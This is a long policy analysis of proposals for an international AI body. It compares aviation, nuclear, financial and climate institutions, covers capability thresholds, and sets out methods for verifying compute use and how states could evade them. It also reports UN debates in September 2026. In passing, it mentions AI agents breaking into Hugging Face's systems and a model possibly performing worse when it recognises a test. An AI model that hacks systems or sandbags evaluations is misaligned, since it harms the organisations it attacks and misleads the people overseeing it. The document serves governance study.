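| | Standards | Checks | Meetings of states | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | States must follow its aviation standards or declare where they differ | Audits governments, not airlines | A council of 36 states and a general assembly | Can suspend voting rights in some disputes |
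| IAEA | Safety standards, mostly advisory | Inspects nuclear sites under agreements with states | A board of 35 states, which can meet in an emergency | Can report a state to the Security Council |
| FSB | Coordinates the bodies that write financial standards | Members review one another | Regular meetings of finance ministries, central banks and regulators | None in law |
| IPCC | None | None | Governments meet to approve its reports | None |

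For standards, the obvious model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The Chicago Convention, which 52 states signed in 1944, created ICAO, which now has 193 members. Its council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. A state that does not comply with a standard has to notify the others, which may then refuse to recognise the certificates of its aircraft and pilots. ICAO cannot ground a plane, but it has little need to, because an airline that flies abroad depends on other states recognising those certificates.

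That also made ICAO possible. Governments controlled the runways, and every country with an airline wanted to use the others'. People reach AI models over the internet, and anyone can copy a model that its developer has released for download. A government can block a service or fine a company that sells in its market, as the EU can, but people can run a downloaded model without going through anything a government controls, as airlines must with runways. ICAO's founders could also draw on decades of engineering practice, whereas AI evaluators are still working out how to measure the same ability consistently.

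The IAEA is the usual model for verification. Its inspectors count and measure a state's nuclear material and compare the results with the state's records. They check whether even small amounts have been diverted, because the agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. The agency opened in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed it and twelve years after Hiroshima. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and many other states accepted inspections partly in return for help with civilian nuclear power.

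Because a model is a computer file and not a scarce physical substance like plutonium, inspectors would more likely have to look for the chips that train and run models. Deciding whom to inspect is a less familiar difficulty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only of members without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which sites to open. An AI agency with the same rules would inspect Finland and Kenya thoroughly but largely leave alone the United States and China, where the most capable models come from. To be useful, it would have to persuade the strongest states to accept the closest inspection.

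The closest model for convening states is the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The G20 set it up in April 2009, less than seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. It brings together authorities from 24 countries, including the United States and China, and from the EU. Its charter creates no legal obligations. Each year it publishes a list of banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system, and national regulators require those banks to hold more capital. Similarly, an international body could identify the most capable AI models, and each government could decide what its own law requires.

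The FSB could start quickly because its members already had financial regulators with legal powers, and because the banking crisis had just cost them a great deal of money. Most governments have no comparable regulator for AI, so they might have no agency to carry out an international agreement. The break-ins of 2026 also cost far less than the banking crisis. Carney, who chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018, has himself proposed a global body for AI.

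The leaders did not list scientific assessment among the institution's functions, but states can hardly meet about a model's abilities unless someone assesses those abilities. The IPCC provides scientific assessments for climate policy. Two UN organisations founded it in 1988, and it now has 195 member governments. Its authors review published research rather than doing their own, and governments approve the main summary line by line. This process is slow (the sixth round of reports took from 2015 to 2023), but a government that has approved every sentence finds it harder to disown the science later.

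The IPCC could begin with decades of public measurements, but companies hold much of the best evidence about frontier models and decide what to release. A model may also be out of date before an eight-year assessment is half finished. The UN's AI Panel is designed to work faster, and published its brief on Hugging Face about two months after the attack became public. Its founding resolution does not require governments to approve the panel's text, which gives them less of a stake in its findings. Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a body needs both scientific independence and political legitimacy, and loses authority if the two get out of balance.

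### Three years of proposals

The best-known early proposal came from Sam Altman and two colleagues at the AI company OpenAI, who wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency could inspect systems above a threshold of ability or computing power, require audits of them and restrict how widely companies used them. It would be much stronger than the body proposed in the Call.

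Two months later Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divided the work among four possible bodies: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. They had doubts about parts of this scheme. For example, standards might not keep up with the technology, and an institution that spreads access to powerful AI could also spread the danger. Planners of the leaders' institution could start from this paper because it shows that a single agency need not do everything. The leaders placed standards and verification in one institution and left access to evaluation to their second request.

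In September 2024, a UN advisory body that Guterres had convened published *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, both of which now exist, along with an exchange for technical standards, a fund and a small AI office. It considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage. It said states might need an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. The leaders have in effect reopened the question of whether to create an international agency, though they do not ask for enforcement.

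Two papers from 2025 go further. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews the proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty with a threshold based on computing power. Developers above the threshold would face audits supervised by a network of AI safety institutes, which could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The existing network would need entirely new legal powers to do this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* addresses why any state would join. It proposes an agency to certify national AI rules and an agreement barring states without certified rules from importing advanced chips. This is closer than most proposals to the bargain behind the IAEA, since states would accept oversight in return for a technology they want. It also depends on the few countries that control the chip supply.

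Some of the 2026 proposals are more cautious. In January the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggested that the Dialogue identify priorities and develop a step-by-step roadmap anchored in the UN. Xinhua reported that Amodei, speaking to the Security Council two days after the Call, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. China has been promoting an international AI organisation of its own.

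### A body for everyone or a smaller club?

The first argument for a universal body is that every country bears the risk. An agent under test in one country can break into computers in any other, yet most countries have no say over the companies that run such tests. The digital rights lawyer Nighat Dad told Stokel-Walker that only a few companies and their host governments can slow AI down, but that the UN can keep everyone else from being just "the track that the AI race is run on". When the Assembly appointed the Panel, Uruguay's representative, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, recalled their demand to be fairly included in shaping how the world governs AI. Universal membership could also help enforcement, because governments are more likely to help enforce a rule they helped write, and because a model banned in thirty countries could still be hosted in another.

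A universal body could also begin without everyone's agreement. The Assembly can commission a study or create a discussion body by majority vote, and if all 193 members voted for or against, 97 votes would be enough. The 117 votes for the Panel's members suggest that such a majority is possible even if the United States objects. But the Assembly can't give a new body the right to enter a data centre in California or Shenzhen. The United States or China would have to agree to that, most likely in a treaty. Oweke called convincing the United States and its allies to trust the UN "an extremely uphill task".

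A club can move faster because fewer governments have to agree, and it can admit only countries that have something to contribute, such as regulators, evaluators or chip factories. It can also keep dangerous test results secret more easily than 193 governments could. But outsiders may see a club's safety rules as a way for rich countries to keep the technology to themselves, and may have little reason to follow them. A club without the countries that build frontier models would also have no right to inspect those models.

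States have combined the two approaches before. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, seven countries that exported nuclear technology began meeting quietly in London. They included the United States and the Soviet Union, despite the Cold War. They agreed on conditions for their exports, including IAEA inspections in the buyer's country. The group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. It used its control over supply to strengthen the IAEA, a much broader organisation, but it could do so only because the main suppliers took part.

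A similar division of labour for AI would leave the sensitive work to a small group that includes the leading AI powers, while the UN would handle what every country needs. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, suggested to Stokel-Walker that the UN concentrate on cross-border problems, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them, so that each country does not have to build its own system. The leaders' wording allows for this division, since they ask UN members to explore an institution but do not say that every member must belong to it.

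## Could such an institution verify rules and set capability thresholds?

An international institution could set a threshold based on computing power almost immediately, since the EU and California have already done so. A threshold based on what a model can do would be closer to the leaders' wording, but evaluators can't yet measure it reliably. Verification is less developed. Inspectors could soon start counting chips and interviewing staff, but the tools for checking what a data centre has computed are mostly unfinished.

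### Counting operations

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by running text through it in small pieces called tokens. Engineers estimate the computing involved as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer uses two to multiply by the parameter and add the result, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those parameters.

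Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The calculation 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU's figure of 10^25.

The main advantage of this kind of threshold is that a developer knows both numbers before training starts. EU law uses this early knowledge by requiring developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold. Test scores could not give as much warning, because a model can't be tested before it is trained.

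The figure becomes outdated, though. In December 2024 Meta released Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, and said it performed about as well as the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. Two models of similar ability, released five months apart, therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10^25 operations, a developer could match it with an eighth of the computing.

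To keep catching the same abilities, a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold. But if the aim is to catch only the frontier, there is a reason to raise it, because developers' budgets have also been growing and Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* uses the term "governance misspecification" for a rule that fails because its proxy no longer tracks what lawmakers cared about. The EU has some protection against this because the Commission can change the threshold and designate models that fall below it.

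A threshold based only on training also misses the extra computing a model can use when it runs, which can improve its results. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model that works through a problem for a million tokens uses a thousand times as much computing as one that answers in a thousand, even if the training figure is the same. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-1, and 88 percent when it used 172 times as much computing per task.

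### Measuring ability

A threshold based on ability avoids the proxy, but someone has to decide how to measure the ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risk, has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Applying that threshold requires deciding how much help is significant.

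One way to find out is to give novices a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task and let half of them use the model. Suppose 5 out of 50 succeed without it and 10 out of 50 with it. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus 4 to plus 24 percentage points, so the model may not have helped at all. The researchers would need about 200 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference. By the time they had recruited and trained that many people, the developer might have released a better model. A low score may also only mean that the researchers didn't find the model's best performance, or that the model recognised the test and performed worse because of it.

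Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The company has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In one earlier revision, it split its threshold for AI research into two levels, one for automating entry-level research work and another for dramatically speeding up progress. Revising thresholds as evidence comes in is sensible, but an institution whose members had to agree on each change would do it much more slowly than a company can.

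Thresholds based on computing power and on capability are probably more useful together. Computing power could determine which developers have to report and submit to tests, and the test results could determine when states meet. That would still miss a small model with an unexpected dangerous ability, so the institution would also need a way to add models below the computing threshold, as the Commission can.

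### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

In November 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, announced that it had crossed one of its own thresholds. Its policy sets two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration". For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice both the rate it would have had without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it had seen before. It must also be plausible that automating research explains much of the doubling.

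Doubling the rate squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that rate, two such years of progress fit into one, and the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Anthropic disclosed the crossing in the paperwork for its share offering. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, the company had published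 an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covers a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

If the institution the leaders proposed had existed that week, nobody would have been obliged to tell it about the crossing. Its staff would have learned of it from a document written for investors, as everybody else did. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that wasn't selling shares, or a Chinese laboratory, could have reached the same point without telling anyone.

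The evidence would have been a bigger difficulty. Anthropic did not reveal which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its forecasts were among the material it redacted from METR's study of its research. Outsiders had also drawn different conclusions from the evidence they had. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted report.

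Delegates can't settle a dispute like that by voting, so they would need a technical panel to read the forecasts in confidence and a rule about who decides when the experts disagree. Accepting a company's own declaration would be quicker, but states would then meet to discuss whichever company was most candid while a less open rival kept working, and companies would soon learn to declare less.

A rule that required observed acceleration would take effect late, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. By the time a trend is clear, the faster research is well under way. That is a good reason for Anthropic's rule to let the company act on expectations, even though outsiders can't check them.

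The United States could have acted without a meeting. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Other governments had no comparable power over the company, but at a meeting they could have asked it to show its forecasts to the panel, compared what their own institutes knew, and started preparing hospitals and banks for more capable attackers.

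They might also have used an offer in Anthropic's policy. The company recommends strict precautions for the whole industry at this threshold, including a strong case that even a malicious insider with full access could do little to help cause a catastrophe. It will not promise to follow them alone, but it has made some commitments that apply if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic also thinks that third parties should ultimately judge developers' safety arguments. States could have asked OpenAI, Google and the leading Chinese companies to make matching commitments, though the companies' confidence in one another would have depended on verification.

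### Six ways to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check one another's compliance with rules on AI, based on a review of the research and interviews with 18 experts. Under its framework, adapted from the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspectors have to confirm that a developer trained and ran its declared models as it claimed, and that those models have the required properties, such as acceptable test results. They also have to confirm that known data centres did no undeclared work and that there are no hidden data centres.

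The whole system is only as effective as the weakest of these checks. Suppose inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a false statement about a declared data centre but only a 20 percent chance of finding a secret one. A state that wants to cheat will build a secret one and face a 20 percent risk of being caught. Even perfect checks only confirm that a developer has followed a technical rule. If the rule sets the wrong limit, a compliant model can still be dangerous.

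The obvious starting point for finding hidden data centres is a chip register, which would record each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onwards. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 5,000 of them would reach the EU's threshold in about 58 days. A register would therefore need to track batches of a few thousand chips, which is feasible because only a few companies make them. It would not show what anyone did with the chips, and it would start with gaps because companies have already sold millions. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Governments could build a register with existing technology, but no international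 one exists.

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips and compare the total with the register. A state could refuse them entry, but an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation. Finding out what the chips have been used for is much harder. The researcher Yonadav Shavit described one method in 2023. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen stretches to check that each saved copy leads to the next. If a developer had falsified 5 percent of the stretches and inspectors reran 60, the chance of missing all the false ones would be 0.95^60, or about 5 percent.

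That calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a false stretch. Developers might design data and code to fool the check, and researchers still need tests that detect this. Another option is a network tap, a device that copies the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing machines, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chips. Both methods also need small computer clusters that each side trusts to run the analysis. Visits could begin as soon as a state agreed to them, but Baker and colleagues list the rest as open research problems.

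Energy monitoring can reveal a large site and show roughly how heavily its chips are being used. A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, which is difficult to hide from the grid operator, though a government that is cheating could order the operator to keep quiet. Meters next to the chips would allow a better check, because inspectors could calculate how much power the declared work should have used and look for a surplus. The margin of error is a serious weakness, because an estimate accurate to within 5 percent could miss the work of 5,000 chips, enough to reach 10^25 operations in two months. Power meters are ordinary equipment, but inspectors would also need tamper-evident enclosures, and nobody has a reliable model of how much power each kind of AI work should use.

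Inspectors would learn the most from checks built into the chips. A chip can be designed to start only if its basic software is approved, and it could keep protected traces of its activity for inspectors to analyse confidentially. Manufacturers already include simpler versions of these features for ordinary security. But a government might not trust a monitoring feature in a chip that a rival's industry designed. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Inspectors would need a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, and states might have to replace chips that lack secure features. A chip that can block forbidden work also gives somebody the power to switch off another country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such use.

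Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and the paper describes them as the closest to ready. If 200 people know about a secret training run and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87 percent. With 20 people, it falls to 18 percent. In practice the chances are not independent, because a government that threatens one employee's family also frightens the others. Inspectors can also interview staff and look for inconsistencies, but this fails if those involved lie convincingly. Automation could weaken both methods, because a company whose AI agents do most of the research needs fewer people to know about it. Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses Claude to speed up its own work.

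National intelligence agencies can look for every kind of violation, including hidden data centres, without anyone's permission, and they are probably already doing so. But their findings are hard for others to check. In February 2003 the United States presented intelligence to the Security Council about Iraqi weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. An institution that relied on such evidence would also depend on what the few countries with large intelligence services chose to share.

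Baker and colleagues group their six approaches a little differently, counting network taps, sensors and staff interviews as separate layers but not a chip register. They conclude that states could eventually have six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI work, and they found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified. But they expect cheats to get round the methods that rely on chips and external devices until research progresses substantially. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That seems possible, but it would be too optimistic to expect it of an institution in its first year.

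### Secrecy, size, copies and speed

Companies and governments will object that verification exposes secrets. Model files and training methods are worth billions and matter for national security. Some arms control treaties have dealt with a similar problem. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors worked for years outside a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah, with rules about what they could measure. For AI, a sealed computer could run the check and report only whether the developer had complied. That would answer the objection if engineers can build such a machine and rivals trust it. Until then, inspectors would have to rely on confidentiality agreements, and METR's experience shows how much a company can withhold under those.

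Small training runs are a harder problem. Baker and colleagues limited their study to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, because checking smaller projects would intrude on ordinary businesses and even home computers. Frontier training is far above that level, so verification could still cover the most capable new models. The limit will protect less over time, however. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Epoch estimated, in two years a developer could do with about 625 chips what takes 5,000 today. Using a finished model may take even less computing, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous without wide deployment. On-chip checks and network taps might cover small uses, but sensors and whistleblowers probably would not.

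Once a model can be downloaded, no institution can recall the copies or stop people from removing its safeguards. An inspection system can therefore only insist on tests before publication, while the model is still in a data centre that inspectors can visit. If the tests reveal a dangerous ability, delaying publication by a few months would give software companies time to repair the flaws the model can find. The delay would help less against biological misuse, where there may be no quick repair.

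The remaining problem is speed. Cotra's article points out that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. That is not a forecast, but replacing the world's AI chips with verifiable ones would take several years even if governments agreed tomorrow. They would have to begin with chip records, staff interviews and protection for whistleblowers, accept that a determined state could evade these checks, and add better equipment as it became available. They could also set thresholds well below the level that worries them, so that they would still have time to meet if a measurement came late. Lower thresholds would cause more false alarms, though, and ministers may stop coming to meetings after repeated false alarms.

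## What was said about AI at the United Nations that week?

On 16 September, six days before the leaders' speeches began, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters in New York that the world faced "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. He spent nearly half of his remarks on AI, according to *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), a UN News report reprinted by Global Issues. "Runaway" may be a paraphrase, since UN News left it outside the quotation marks, but the Associated Press used the same word about his 22 September speech in *UN chief says power has polarized the world and urges leaders to* (2026), published by ABC News.

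Guterres probably meant "existential" more loosely than Hubinger, who warned that AI could kill everyone. Guterres put inequality on the same list, though few people think it could wipe out humanity. He was placing AI among the gravest problems governments face, and he gave no probabilities.

Guterres also told the reporters that voluntary pauses in AI development would not work if only a few countries took part. In his last address to the General Assembly, he called for "responsible pacing" of AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response to the week from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The two remarks are consistent if he wanted countries to slow down jointly, which would go further than the Call, in which the leaders do not ask anyone to slow down. He also proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according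 to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). A Secretary-General can't make states adopt such proposals, and he had little more than three months left in office.

### The Security Council meeting

France held the Security Council presidency for September and used it to convene a meeting on AI and international security. Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l’ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026) reports that a French diplomatic source was already talking about the plan on 14 September. The dinner in Rovaniemi took place around that day, so the plan and the Call date from about the same time.

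Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that the meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

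France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, presided. His government argued that AI was making expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry available to more people, some of whom would use it to do harm. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains that this argument would bring AI within the Council's remit of international peace and security. Barrot urged states to write common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age.

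Four people briefed the Council. Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke first. Three chief executives followed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into. Amodei and Delangue spoke by video link. Most of the requests below come from Xinhua's English report, and Bengio's call for licensing comes from Stanciuc's.

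| | Testing and standards | Incidents | Also asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Licensing of frontier AI | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | International agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Altman | Common ways to measure abilities and assess risks | Fast, accurate reports, and secure channels for sharing new threats | No building of systems without strong evidence that people can keep them safe |
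| Amodei | Common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways for states to verify commitments | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |
| Delangue | Stronger global standards for monitoring | Mandatory sharing of full agent traces | Wider use of open-source AI |

Much of this matches the Call, published two days earlier. All four wanted better incident reporting, and Amodei's second request is close to what the leaders mean by "enable verification". In Xinhua's account, none of the four asked for a new international institution, although a verification system would need an organization to run it.

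Bengio was the harshest critic of the companies. He told the ambassadors that they admit their products pose catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions". He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed what the agents did over the summer. He also rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down.

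Any one company could slow down, though it would risk falling behind. The argument works better against the three leading American companies as a group, because if they slowed down together, none would lose ground to the other two. They would still have to worry about Chinese developers and about competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Governments can help with both problems. Altman seemed to accept that governments should have a say, telling the Council that the biggest decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

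Delangue disagreed with the others about secrecy. An agent trace is a record of every step an agent took. Stanciuc reported that Hugging Face's timeline of the July attack contains about 17,600 actions over five days, or roughly one every 25 seconds. Other companies could use records like that to look for the same pattern in their own systems. But the records may also contain working attack methods and stolen passwords, so publishing them in full could help the next attacker. The secure channels that Altman proposed would reduce this danger but would leave most of the world dependent on whoever controls them. Delaying publication long enough for people to repair the flaws might satisfy both men.

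Delangue also told the Council that his company had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). This complicates the case for stricter safeguards, because safeguards that block discussion of an attack may block the victim as well as the attacker. Delangue concluded that the biggest danger is "asymmetry", with powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and countries. He has an interest in that conclusion because his company's business is sharing open models, but the problem of restrictions hindering defenders is real.

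While the Council was meeting, Albanese told reporters elsewhere in New York about the Medicare break-in.

When the members spoke, Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must control AI, but said each state should choose its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed global governance of AI, while China's and Britain's representatives supported international cooperation.

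The Council does not seem to have adopted anything. The meeting was a briefing, which does not need to end with a text, and neither Xinhua nor the AP report *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) mentions a resolution or an agreed statement.

### What the Council could have done

On paper the Security Council is the most powerful body in the UN. If it decides something threatens international peace, it can give orders that all 193 member states must follow. It has also used this power to make general rules. In 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, it adopted resolution 1373, which required every state to make financing terrorism a crime. Three years later it required every state to have laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups.

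The Council could similarly adopt a resolution requiring every government to make AI developers test their most capable models and report serious incidents. Unlike the Call, such a resolution would bind states that had never agreed to it, including those where the leading companies are based.

A Security Council resolution requiring mandatory testing would need votes from nine of the 15 members, and any of the five permanent members could veto it alone. The American and Russian speeches on 23 September make it hard to imagine either country letting such a resolution pass.

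Permanent members can't veto a discussion in the Security Council, because adding an item to the agenda is a procedural matter that needs only nine votes, so France could hold its meeting. The Council can also issue a presidential statement, which has political weight but doesn't normally bind anyone. All 15 members have to agree to the wording, so any of them can block it. Earlier that month the Council had been about to adopt its first such statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over the language on technology, among other things, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), which covered the meeting of 11 September. Members broadly agree on terrorism. A statement on who should control AI would have been harder to negotiate, and France had only days to do it.

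Guterres had acknowledged before the week began that the Council was paralysed when it came to ending conflicts, according to Associated Press' *Preparing to leave office, with world beset by problems, UN chief talks* (2026). AI is now another subject on which the permanent members disagree. A public meeting was probably the most France could have achieved, and it at least put the main positions on the record. The Council returned to AI on 24 November to discuss how AI and drones are changing war, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

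### The speeches in the General Assembly

The general debate is the series of speeches leaders and ministers give at the start of each Assembly session. At its close on 28 September, the Assembly's President, Khalilur Rahman, reported that 128 of the 194 speakers' delegations had raised AI. More had mentioned it than climate change or human rights, according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026), another UN News text. Rahman said only five delegations had raised AI four years earlier. The contrast is large partly because the September 2022 debate took place about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The count includes any mention of AI, whether the speaker wanted to restrict it or get more of it.

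Stubb, who backed the Call, pressed for stronger controls, according to Aguirre. Emmanuel Macron, whose government joined the Call that week, supported mandatory testing and wanted independent checks on AI companies. He said "we must build the capacity to audit these models" instead of relying on a few private actors. But he also said that France intended to take part in the race to develop frontier models, and he wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models.

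Some leaders who had not signed at the launch criticised the companies more sharply. Brazil's President, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. He said it would be "an unforgivable historical omission" not to address the regulation of big technology companies and AI. Brazil was not on the Call's first list, but Lula's speech suggests he thought regulation was needed. He may not have signed because he objected to the Call bypassing the UN, or because nobody asked him in time.

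Ukraine's President, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, was more worried about weapons. He warned that AI could soon "begin to decide what happens on the battlefield" and said his country needed peace before then. Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan told AP that the month before, a Russian drone that seemed to be using AI had chosen a target by itself and killed three Ukrainians. The Call would do little about this, because it addresses companies that build general-purpose models and does not mention weapons. Countries were discussing weapons in separate talks in Geneva.

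Neither Borenstein and Peltz nor Xinhua quoted a head of state or government who asked for a general slowdown or a ban on superintelligence. Another leader may have done so in one of the 128 speeches that touched on AI, but the best-known requests to go slower that week came from Guterres and Bengio, neither of whom governs a country.

Other leaders worried mainly about missing out. South Korea's President, Lee Jae Myung, said the AI revolution could bring new prosperity, but would deepen inequality "unless we are properly prepared for it". He promised a global AI hub where international organisations, development banks, companies and universities would work on problems such as climate change, health and food security. South Korea had not signed the Call either. The leaders behind it had tried to address the worry about missing out with their wording about not widening the gap between countries,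 and with their second request, on access to expertise. But access to evaluators is very different from access to computing power, which is what Macron and many poorer countries want.

The most prominent opponent was Donald Trump, who said that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

### Reactions outside government

The Future of Life Institute published its statement on 24 September, the day after the Council meeting. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, called the leaders' appeals inspiring, and welcomed their "calls for pacing, coordination, and capacity-building", but said that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions". He wanted every country to do four things immediately:

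- license AI systems, with companies having to guarantee before development and again before release that a system is safe and controllable
- make companies liable for serious harm, and their executives criminally liable
- halt the development of the most dangerous abilities, especially recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI)
- shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of the market.

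These demands fill a gap in the Call because each gives governments something to enforce. They do not depend on the UN, since any parliament could pass such laws for its own market. The weak point is the word "guarantee". If Bengio is right that the companies have no convincing way to make their most powerful systems safe, no company could honestly give a guarantee, and the licensing law would in practice ban new frontier models. Aguirre might well accept that result, but most of the governments that signed the Call have not said they would. A law that required strong evidence of safety, the test Altman proposed to the Council, would be easier to pass, but somebody would have to decide how strong the evidence must be.

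Delangue told the Council that describing AI as if it were human and using images from science fiction increase public fear, and should not drive decisions about the technology. Barrot had compared the current state of AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Delangue's warning carries some weight because his company had been the victim of the summer's best-known attack, and he still wanted more transparency rather than less AI. He also supported testing and incident reports.

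Daniel Forti, who follows the UN for the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told AP that the organisation was "not in the driver's seat" on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet". The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, similarly saw the UN's young institutions as one of three separate settings in which governments were working on AI that week, alongside coalitions of like-minded states and a narrow arrangement between the United States and China on AI incidents. The Call came from one such coalition, though its signatories want the UN to take up their third request.

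### Did the Assembly take up the Call?

The Call seems to have had little direct influence on the speeches. AP's report on the Council, Xinhua's accounts of the Council and the Assembly, and the UN's summary of the general debate do not mention it. Individual signatories may have cited it, but if many speakers had, these reports would probably have mentioned it.

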